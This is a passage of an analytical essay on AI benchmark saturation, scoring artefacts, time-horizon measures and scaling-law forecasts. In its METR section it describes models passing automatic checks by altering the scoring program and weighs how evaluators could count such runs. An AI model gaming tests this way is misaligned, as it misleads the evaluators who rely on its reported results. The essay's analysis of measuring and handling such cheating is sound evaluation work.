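If none of the faulty problems could be passed, the original Tier 4 had a ceiling of 62%. Even experts evidently make errors when writing problems, and errors in very hard problems are difficult to find because few people can solve them independently. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement, reports that the correction raised all scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The original test was therefore still useful for comparing models, but misleading about how close they were to solving every problem.

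The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means the model solved 40 of the other 41. It later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

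The correction explains only a small part of the rise. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if the best model of 2025 had also deserved credit for all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, it would have solved about 15 of the remaining 43, or 35%.

A score of 40 out of 41 is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar problems runs from about 87% to just under 100%, so the benchmark might not be able to detect a real improvement in a later model. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI, which developed Astra, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Comparing Astra's results on that subset with its results on the rest would show whether access mattered, although with so few problems only a large effect would be detectable.

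### The saturation index

Audits like these take a lot of expert time. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index takes only a few minutes to calculate from a leaderboard, but it answers a narrower question. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

where the gap is s₁ − s₅ and

standard error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α)

Here n is the number of questions, and α controls how much a larger test reduces the estimated noise. With α = 1, the formula uses n itself, and with the default α = 0.5, it uses the square root of n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no estimated noise.

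Suppose a test has 400 questions, with a best score of 0.90 and a fifth-best of 0.86.

| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap (points) | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45.9 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 20 | 10.3 | 0.86 | High |
| 1 | 400 | 2.3 | 0.05 | Low |

The same five models therefore look almost indistinguishable at the default setting and fairly distinct when the full sample size is used (α = 1). The low index at α = 1 is also misleading. The gap there is 1.74 standard errors, below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require before they call two models statistically different. Five equally good models with independent errors would, by chance, have an average gap of about 1.65 standard errors between the best and fifth-best scores. That corresponds to an index of 0.07, also in the "low" category. The default setting offsets this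 problem only by overstating the noise, by a factor of 4.5 for 400 questions and 10 for 10,000.

In some cases the sample-size setting hardly matters. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the top five scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned only 1.3 points in early 2026. At scores near 80%, that spread gives an index of 0.99 by default and 0.77 with the full sample size, so the test is saturated or stagnant either way. The same models' scores spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, so the models still differed in ways that the programming test could not detect.

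Akhtar and colleagues place 29 of 60 benchmarks in their two highest categories, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach 0.9. The share above 0.7 is 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, but the trend with age is not statistically significant. Multiple-choice tests did no worse than tests with open-ended answers. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks are private, far too few to show that secrecy has no effect.

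Larger benchmarks tended to have lower index values. This is partly due to the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The correlation may therefore overstate how much adding questions would extend a benchmark's useful life.

The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it does not account for how high the scores are. Two top scores of 0.42 and 0.40 can give a very high value. Such scores might reflect a limit of current models, which a new training method could remove, or a fault in the test. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* applies the index to four types of task. Mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had high saturation at scores well below the maximum. The paper interprets the writing result as a sign that the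 best answer depends on subjective judgement. That is plausible, but inconsistent graders or models with similar weaknesses would produce the same pattern.

### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a curve

A test's scoring formula can distort measured progress even when none of its items are faulty. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such distortion explains many *emergent abilities*, skills that seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. Researchers had often scored these skills by exact match, where an answer with one wrong digit scores zero.

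As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors compound over a long solution. On a task with 20 steps and independent errors, a model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p^20. In the invented example below, −log(p) starts at 0.5 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, so it follows a power law with an exponent of 0.30 and no floor.

| Compute (units) | Success per step | Success on the whole task | Gain from the last tenfold increase (points) |
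|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 0.005% | – |
| 10 | 77.8% | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 88.2% | 8.1% | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 93.9% | 28.4% | 20.3 |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | 53.2% | 24.8 |
| 100,000 | 98.4% | 72.9% | 19.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 12.4 |

The success rate on the whole task barely rises at first, even though the model is already much more reliable at each step. With 100 questions, a model at 10 units has about an even chance of scoring zero, so a researcher could conclude that more compute had not helped. With 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 67 right. A larger test can reveal early progress even if the scoring rule stays the same.

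Schaeffer and colleagues supported their argument with arithmetic experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy appeared to jump when they scored answers by exact match, but progress looked much smoother when they counted how many tokens had to change to make an answer correct. They also created apparent jumps in image models' performance by choosing a strict metric.

The original result still matters when the metric changes. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact match is often what people care about. A nearly right answer to an arithmetic problem is still wrong. A sudden improvement on such a task matters to users even if a smoother measure would have predicted it.

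Other evidence suggests that some jumps are not produced by the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, on continuous measures as well as on accuracy. The scoring formula can therefore explain many flat stretches, but not all of them.

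If a model gets each step right 93.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 28% chance of completing all 20 steps correctly. If the errors instead occur together, because the model either understands a problem or gets most of it wrong, the success rate could be as high as 93.9%. Researchers need to record results for individual steps to find out which case is closer to the truth.

The smoother metric, success per step, can mislead at the top of the scale. Between 100,000 and 1,000,000 units, it rises by only 0.8 points, which looks like a plateau, while success on the whole task rises by 12 points. Reporting both metrics would prevent either mistake, as would plotting the error per step on a logarithmic axis, where this example would show steady progress throughout.

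### When a suite runs out of long tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a maximum score. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a suite, then fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A simplified version of the curve is

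success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success declines with length.

The horizon can rise indefinitely, but the suite contains a limited number of long tasks. With k = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks. A model with a 64-hour horizon succeeds on 98% and 80%, respectively. If the suite has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, the expected difference between the models on those tasks is three successes, or about 1.5 standard errors, even though one horizon is four times the other. The horizon estimate then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks.

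In 2026, METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as at least 16 hours. If later models also received values around 16 hours, the trend would appear to flatten because the suite lacked suitable tasks. Conversely, one or two lucky successes on the longest tasks can produce an enormous overestimate.

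The treatment of cheating adds further uncertainty. A model may find a way to pass a task's automatic check without doing the work, for example by changing the scoring program. Suppose it attempts ten 16-hour tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. With k = 1, these tasks alone would give the following estimates:

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
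|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 21.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 37.3 hours |

Counting runs that exploit a loophole as failures gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but it assumes the model would have failed without the loophole. Leaving these runs out assumes the model would have done as well on these tasks as on the others, although models may cheat more often on harder tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to satisfy the checker, which is a poor guide to useful work. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Until then, evaluators should publish the estimate under more than one of these rules, especially when comparing models that cheat at different rates.

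### Noise ceilings from annotator disagreement

Some test questions have no single correct answer. If people disagree about which emotion a comment expresses, the answer key depends on who labelled the comment. Researchers sometimes use this disagreement to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the highest score any model could be expected to get given how people label the data.

The simplest case is a comment that 60% of people would label angry and 40% disgusted. A model that always answers "angry" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no other strategy does better. The ceiling for this comment is therefore 60%, even for a model that understands it perfectly.

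A model can legitimately exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. If 60% of people would label a comment "angry" and the other 40% would all choose a second label, two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always answers "angry" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The ceiling also depends on how the answer key combines the labels. If the key is the majority vote of three people, "angry" is correct about 65% of the time, and with 101 people it is correct about 98% of the time. Adding annotators can therefore raise the ceiling even if the comment and the model stay the same.

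Estimating the ceiling is difficult when each item has only a few labels. If 60% of people would give a comment one label and 40% would give it the other, three labellers will all agree 28% of the time, which makes the comment look unambiguous. The largest share among three labels averages 76%, compared with the true 60%. A researcher who uses these shares without correction will estimate the unavoidable error at 24% instead of 40%, and will overestimate how much a better model could improve.

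*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the unavoidable error in predicting emotion labels on GoEmotions, a collection of comments with an average of 3.4 labels each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a widely used classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Calculating the unavoidable error directly from the observed label shares gave 25.8%, while a method designed to correct for small samples gave 39.1%. The classifier could still remove about a third of its errors by the first estimate, but had already reached the limit by the second.

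Some disagreement comes from careless labelling rather than real ambiguity in the comment. Inoshita tried to separate the two with a statistical model of each annotator's error rate. He also used one group of annotators to estimate the ceiling and another to score the classifier, so that chance patterns in one set of labels could not influence both. Depending on the combination of methods, the estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible and indicates that the ceiling estimate is wrong.

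The only conclusion that held across further checks with different settings was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable. This figure applies to that classifier, group of annotators and set of labels. It means that a better model could not remove all the errors, but it doesn't establish that progress has stopped.

More labels per item would narrow the range of ceiling estimates. On BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with an average of 8.5 labels per item, the estimates differed by about 5 points, compared with 10 to 13 on GoEmotions. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so a direct test would collect many labels for a random sample of items and recalculate the ceiling as labels are added. If the estimate stops changing, researchers can compare it with the score at which a model plateaus.

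## Comparisons across released models

Only a few companies can afford to train a series of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) to see how performance depends on compute. Other researchers can compare released models by plotting their benchmark scores against estimates of their training compute and fitting a curve to the average or the upper edge of the points. These models differ in more than compute, so the slope of the curve also reflects the effects of those other differences.

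### What else differs between models

Algorithms, data and post-training (training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning) all improve with time. Suppose a small model scores 40 in 2023 and a model with ten times the compute scores 50. By 2025, better methods raise the scores at those compute budgets to 55 and 65. In both years, ten times the compute adds 10 points. But an analyst who compares the large 2023 model with the small 2025 one will conclude that more compute lowers the score by 5 points, and one who compares the small 2023 model with the large 2025 one will conclude that it raises the score by 25.

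Adjusting for the release date solves the problem in this example because the new methods help equally at both budgets. Real methods often help large models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Adopting it might have the same effect as using 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as much in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer adopts the design while moving from the smaller budget to the larger, the share of progress attributed to the design depends on which budget the analyst uses to measure its benefit.

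The effect of data is just as hard to separate from the effect of compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* attributes most recent progress to more and better training data, and notes that developers now use a lot of compute to produce that data. Small models also often learn from the outputs of larger ones, and a small model's training compute does not include the compute used for the larger model.

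Many developers do not disclose their compute, so it has to be estimated. Errors in the estimates make a fitted line too flat, even if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low. If the models' true compute typically differs from the average by a factor of ten and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the fitted slope will be about a fifth too shallow. If true compute typically differs from the average by only a factor of three, as it might among the leading models of one year, the slope will be half what it should be.

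Developers also choose which models to release. If a developer withholds a very large model because it performed worse than expected, the chart lacks the point that would have shown the curve flattening.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced a way to use many model families together despite these differences. A family is a set of models that a developer trained with a similar recipe at several sizes. Their hypothesis is that all families share a few underlying capabilities and differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them:

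capability = starting level + efficiency × log(compute)

Each model family has its own starting level and efficiency. A second equation, which is the same for every family, uses an S-curve to convert capabilities into the error rate on a particular task.

Ruan and colleagues measured the capabilities by applying principal component analysis to standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that explains most of the variation between models, then the combination that explains most of what is left, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

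Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90% of its variance. A typical family has only three to five models, however, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The components were more useful for predicting other tests. When Ruan and colleagues fitted their equation to 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, it predicted the scores of 30 larger models on several difficult tasks much better than an equation that used compute directly. Predictions they published in advance also held up on newer models.

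However, the method cannot detect a ceiling below 100%, because in its equation for each task, error always approaches zero as capability grows. It also predicts performance from other benchmark scores, so a good prediction shows that scores rise together, but not whether the cause is compute, data or better algorithms.

### Fitting the upper edge

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and evaluated more than 2,000 further models themselves.

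The highest score at each budget would be a poor measure of what is attainable, because it rises with the number of models tested. If scores at some budget follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. A single suspicious model can also set the maximum. One variant of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The next best variant of the same base model scored 8%.

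Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models at a given compute budget do not exceed. Their fitting procedure penalises each point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models are above it. The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 42% on GPQA, a set of science questions.

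To test whether the curves hold over time, the team divided the leaderboard into four periods, fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A 2-point shortfall doubles the share of models above the curve, from the intended 2% to 4%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The largest error was on MATH Level 5, where newer models exceeded the old curve.

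These tests covered only compute budgets that occurred in both periods, so they show that a curve can still fit models released several months later, but not that it holds at higher compute. As in the earlier sections, fitting a sigmoid also assumes that there is a ceiling. The horizontal axis counts only the base model's pretraining compute, so heavier reinforcement learning would appear as a shift of the curve over time. This may partly explain the mathematics results.

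Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to their six benchmarks. The first three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first component's upper edge rose clearly with compute. The upper edges of the second and third were almost flat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scaling seen on the leaderboard comes largely from advances in one component.

Part of this result follows from the method. Principal components are uncorrelated across the models in the data, so if the first closely tracks compute, a linear relationship with compute can explain little of the variation in the others. The later components also tend to measure contrasts, such as how much better a model is at mathematics than at other subjects. If mathematics scores rise with compute at the same rate as other scores, the contrast stays flat. Two flat components are therefore weak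 evidence that some skills do not improve with compute.

### Hooker's case against scale

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is now uncertain and changing quickly. Her main evidence is that small recent models routinely beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard and finds that the trend is systematic.

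She attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning, learning from a larger model's outputs, step-by-step reasoning and looking up documents. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Results on actual tasks often follow irregular curves, and researchers fit them to too few models. She expects future gains to come from inference compute, synthetic data that developers can adapt to their goals, and better ways for people to work with AI.

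Her examples are good evidence that a larger model is not necessarily a better one, but weaker evidence about the return to compute. Llama-3 8B is newer than Falcon 180B, so the comparison is like the one above between the large 2023 model and the small 2025 model. Parameter count is also a poor proxy for compute. The developers report training Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon 180B's training compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

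Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's leaderboard analysis on the version she had used and on a second version with harder tests. On the first version, scores on all six tests had stopped improving by the third of the four periods they studied, and more compute brought little or no gain on every test except MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. They attribute this to tests that were too old or had leaked into training data. On the second version, small models often matched large ones in mathematics but remained well behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

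Even the mathematics result may reflect the top of the scale more than a declining value of size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters could recently reach 94% on MATH Level 5 and 52% on MMLU-Pro. Their fitted equation (taking its logarithms as natural ones) implies the following for a model with 70 billion parameters:

| Test | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Gain (points) | Odds of a correct answer multiply by |
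|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 94% | 98% | 4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 71% | 19 | 2.2 |

Model size has a much larger effect on MMLU-Pro than on mathematics when measured in percentage points, but a larger effect on mathematics when measured in odds. The larger model would make less than a third as many errors in mathematics as the smaller one.

Charts like Hooker's also compare each large model with the best small model so far. This favors small models because people submit far more of them, so their best score comes from many more attempts. In the first period of the second leaderboard, there were 167 variants of Llama-3 8B and 26 of Llama-3 70B.

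Hooker's later statements go further than her essay. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), she says "scaling laws are broken now" because the transformer architecture no longer yields gains from scale. None of the evidence above establishes that. She also has a commercial interest in the question. Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) reports that her new company, Adaption Labs, is developing models that learn continuously and efficiently, as an alternative to ever larger ones. In the same article, she predicted that no frontier developer would quadruple the size of its model within the next year. Even if she is right, the reason could be cost rather than a performance ceiling.

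### The "wall" of November 2024

The debate about scale became widely known in November 2024, when several news organisations reported that the largest developers were disappointed with their newest models. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the reports. According to The Information, some OpenAI employees said that a model called Orion improved on its predecessors much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better at coding. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

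Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". OpenAI had just released o1, a model that uses more compute at inference.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling study, said more cautiously that scaling would probably continue, but that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to support this, because nobody has a theoretical explanation for why scaling works.

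The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In his view, the measures that improve with scale, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, do not capture real comprehension, and scaling laws are observations that may stop holding. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, concluded that "pure scaling has not worked". He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that current models were all "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". He also cited Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made basic errors. For example, its output to Marcus described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. He expected inference compute to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data.

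None of this evidence could show whether the return to compute had fallen. The news reports relied on anonymous employees and gave no loss curves or compute figures. A smaller jump between models might only mean that compute had grown by a smaller factor. Grok 3's errors are also compatible with an unbroken scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the compute removes only 13% of the removable error, so users would still see most of the old mistakes. With an exponent of 0.3, it removes 56%. To tell these two cases apart, Marcus would have needed both models' error rates on the same questions.

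Nearly everyone quoted had a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, and Sutskever's company had far less money for compute than its competitors. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called it premature to declare model scaling dead. It also criticised industry leaders for changing their position so quickly and advised against trusting their forecasts.

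OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and later discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the model's technical improvements as consistent with scaling laws, which counts against a sudden break in the pretraining curve. The report takes the model's withdrawal as a sign that further scaling may not bring proportionate economic value. Pretraining loss can therefore keep falling as predicted even when further scaling is worth less than it costs.

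### Progress since then

To follow progress over several years, researchers need a measure that outlasts individual benchmarks, most of which become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many of them. Each model receives one number for its capability, and each benchmark receives one for its difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses all these numbers together so that the following equation comes as close as possible to the published scores:

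score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one 160, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model at 167 should score 94% and 67%. The hard benchmark separates the two models more clearly, by 40 percentage points rather than 21. Models tested on both benchmarks connect the two scales, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common. As with Elo ratings, the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary.

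The table lists some models that held the highest score on the index, according to Epoch. The last column is calculated from the scores and release months.

| Model | Release | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rates depend on which models an analyst picks, and the values change slightly when Epoch updates the index. Epoch itself estimated, from data up to December 2025, that the best score had grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither estimate is consistent with a general halt in late 2024.

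These rates are per year, but the claim about pretraining concerns the return per unit of compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as the estimates cited by Kim and colleagues suggest for pretraining, a gain of 15 points a year could come entirely from compute, with each tenfold increase adding 25 points. It could also be that a tenfold increase adds only 10 points, so that compute contributes 6 points a year and better methods contribute 9. The yearly trend would be the same for either split, or for any split between them.

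GPT-5 broke the usual pattern in which newer models also use more compute. Epoch estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it set a new record on the index. Something other than the total amount of training compute must therefore have more than made up for the reduction. But that does not mean that compute had stopped helping. Suppose GPT-5 used half as much compute and scored 5 points higher:

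| Assumed gain from ten times the compute | Effect of halving compute | Contribution of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | +5.0 |
| 10 points | −3.0 | +8.0 |
| 25 points | −7.5 | +12.5 |

All three rows fit the observation, so the comparison cannot show which return is correct. Training models with GPT-5's recipe at several compute levels would be informative, but OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

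The AI news outlet Transformer gives practical reasons for OpenAI's decision. Companies had to divide limited compute between pretraining, post-training and inference, and they lacked enough of it in one place to do a much larger training run efficiently. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a better model by the summer of 2025, and improving the model's reasoning was a faster way to do that. A company that expected very large returns from pretraining might have waited, so the decision is some evidence about relative returns at that time, but not about a ceiling.

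The later record therefore affects the claims made during the debate differently.

| Claim | What the later record implies |
|---|---|
| Andreessen: models are hitting the same ceiling on capabilities | Contradicted, since the best index score rose by about 25 points after December 2024 |
| Altman: there is no wall | Supported for AI progress overall, untested for pretraining alone |
| Amodei: scaling will probably continue | Progress continued, but the record does not separate the part due to scale |
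| Sutskever: the results of scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Doubtful in a strict sense because of GPT-4.5, but largely untested |
| Marcus: pure scaling will not produce artificial general intelligence | Untested, because developers changed methods as well as scale |
| Marcus: systems remain unreliable on open-ended problems | Mostly untested by the index, which measures benchmark scores |

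### Ord on the newer uses of compute

If progress now comes from reinforcement learning and inference, the return on those matters more than the return on pretraining. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly. He said it helps mostly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought well, and that it improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive AI progress. Since the growth of pretraining compute had also stalled, he expected more of the future gains to come from inference compute and progress to be slower than many people had thought.

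An invented example shows why the distinction matters.

| Model | Accuracy with 1,000 tokens per answer | Accuracy with 10,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 32% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning adds 6 points of accuracy when answers stay at their original length. The other 24 points require ten times as many tokens per answer. A developer pays for training once, but the longer answers add a cost every time the model runs. A chart of accuracy against training compute would show the full 30-point gain but not this recurring cost.

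The same numbers also allow a reply to Ord that calling the improvement a gain from inference understates the effect of training. Training alone adds 6 points, and longer answers without the training add only 2, but together they add 30, so most of the gain comes from combining them.

The ScaleRL experiments partly support both sides. Raising the output limit raised the fitted ceiling, which is consistent with Ord's view that length matters. But the longest run made most of its eventual gain during a single tenfold increase in compute, which is a large return. A direct test of Ord's claim would compare models before and after reinforcement learning, using the same number of tokens per answer, at several training budgets.

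Some developers are more optimistic about inference compute. Platformer quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, as saying that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand of poker helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker may be an unusually favourable case, since inference compute was slightly less effective than training compute in Hex.

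The stall in pretraining may also be temporary. If Transformer is right that a shortage of computing resources caused it, larger runs could resume as developers build more data centres. Developers can also train new models on the successful answers that reinforcement learning produces, as Dwarkesh Podcast describes. The next model could then learn in training some of what the previous model had to work out at inference, which would reduce the compute needed for each use.

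The index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, but it does not test Ord's argument directly because it does not hold the cost per answer constant. If he is right, progress at a fixed cost per answer should be noticeably slower than the 14 to 15 points a year that Epoch estimates.

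## How extrapolated curves have fared

Nobody can score Ord's forecast yet, but many older forecasts can now be compared with actual results. These predicted a model's pretraining loss, its score on a benchmark, or the date by which a capability would arrive, and the loss forecasts have been the most accurate.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate, but it published neither the size of the error nor GPT-4's compute, so outsiders can judge the accuracy only from a chart.

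Marin, an open language-model project, trained a series of models called Delphi with one recipe and budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the final loss was within 0.2% of it. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar result for models of particle-collision data. A scaling law fitted to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP predicted the loss of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times more compute, to within 0.66%.

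These percentages look more impressive than they are, because loss changes slowly and part of it is a floor that never changes. With a forecast of 2.25, a floor of 1.80 and an exponent b of 0.18, a loss 0.2% above the forecast is what the curve predicts for 5% less compute, and a loss 1% above it is what the curve predicts for 24% less. Still, with the same constants, a forecast of no change over a 300-fold increase in compute would have been off by 36%. The Delphi forecast was therefore a much harder test than the 100,000-GPU-hour forecast in reinforcement learning, where assuming no change would have worked nearly as well.

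Other loss forecasts have been less accurate. In the held-out test described in the section on curve fitting, the Chinchilla law was off by 9% to 10% on runs with up to 1,024 times more compute. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested a shorter extrapolation on the original Chinchilla runs, using fits to 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the larger ones. A power law had an average error of 1.34%, while a quadratic surface in the logarithms had 0.79%, even though a parabola cannot level off at a floor. A later Marin model did better than forecast, finishing below its registered loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

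Tuning probably explains part of the difference between good and bad forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

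Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the small model and a 73% chance for the large one. A team that tries the same number of settings at every size will usually tune its small models worst, which can create the false floor described in the section on pretraining.

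Even well-tuned scaling laws became unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the measurements but diverged farther away because their estimated floors varied widely.

In a comparison of two transformer designs, the forecast of which would do better in the long run depended on an assumption about the floor, the loss at which a fitted curve levels off. One design normalises the network's internal signals before each layer's main calculation, and the other normalises them after it. Normalising before gave lower loss at every model size near those tested. The fitted curves predicted that normalising after would eventually do better, at sizes nobody had trained, if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one.

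### Turning a loss into a score

Most users care about what a model can do, so forecasters often predict loss from compute and then predict a benchmark score from that loss, using a curve fitted to models for which they have both. This second curve can magnify a small error in the predicted loss. If accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as loss falls from 2.36 to 2.14, a 1% error in loss near the middle of that range shifts the predicted accuracy by 11 points, and a 0.2% error shifts it by 2 points. The same errors have little effect where the score barely changes with loss.

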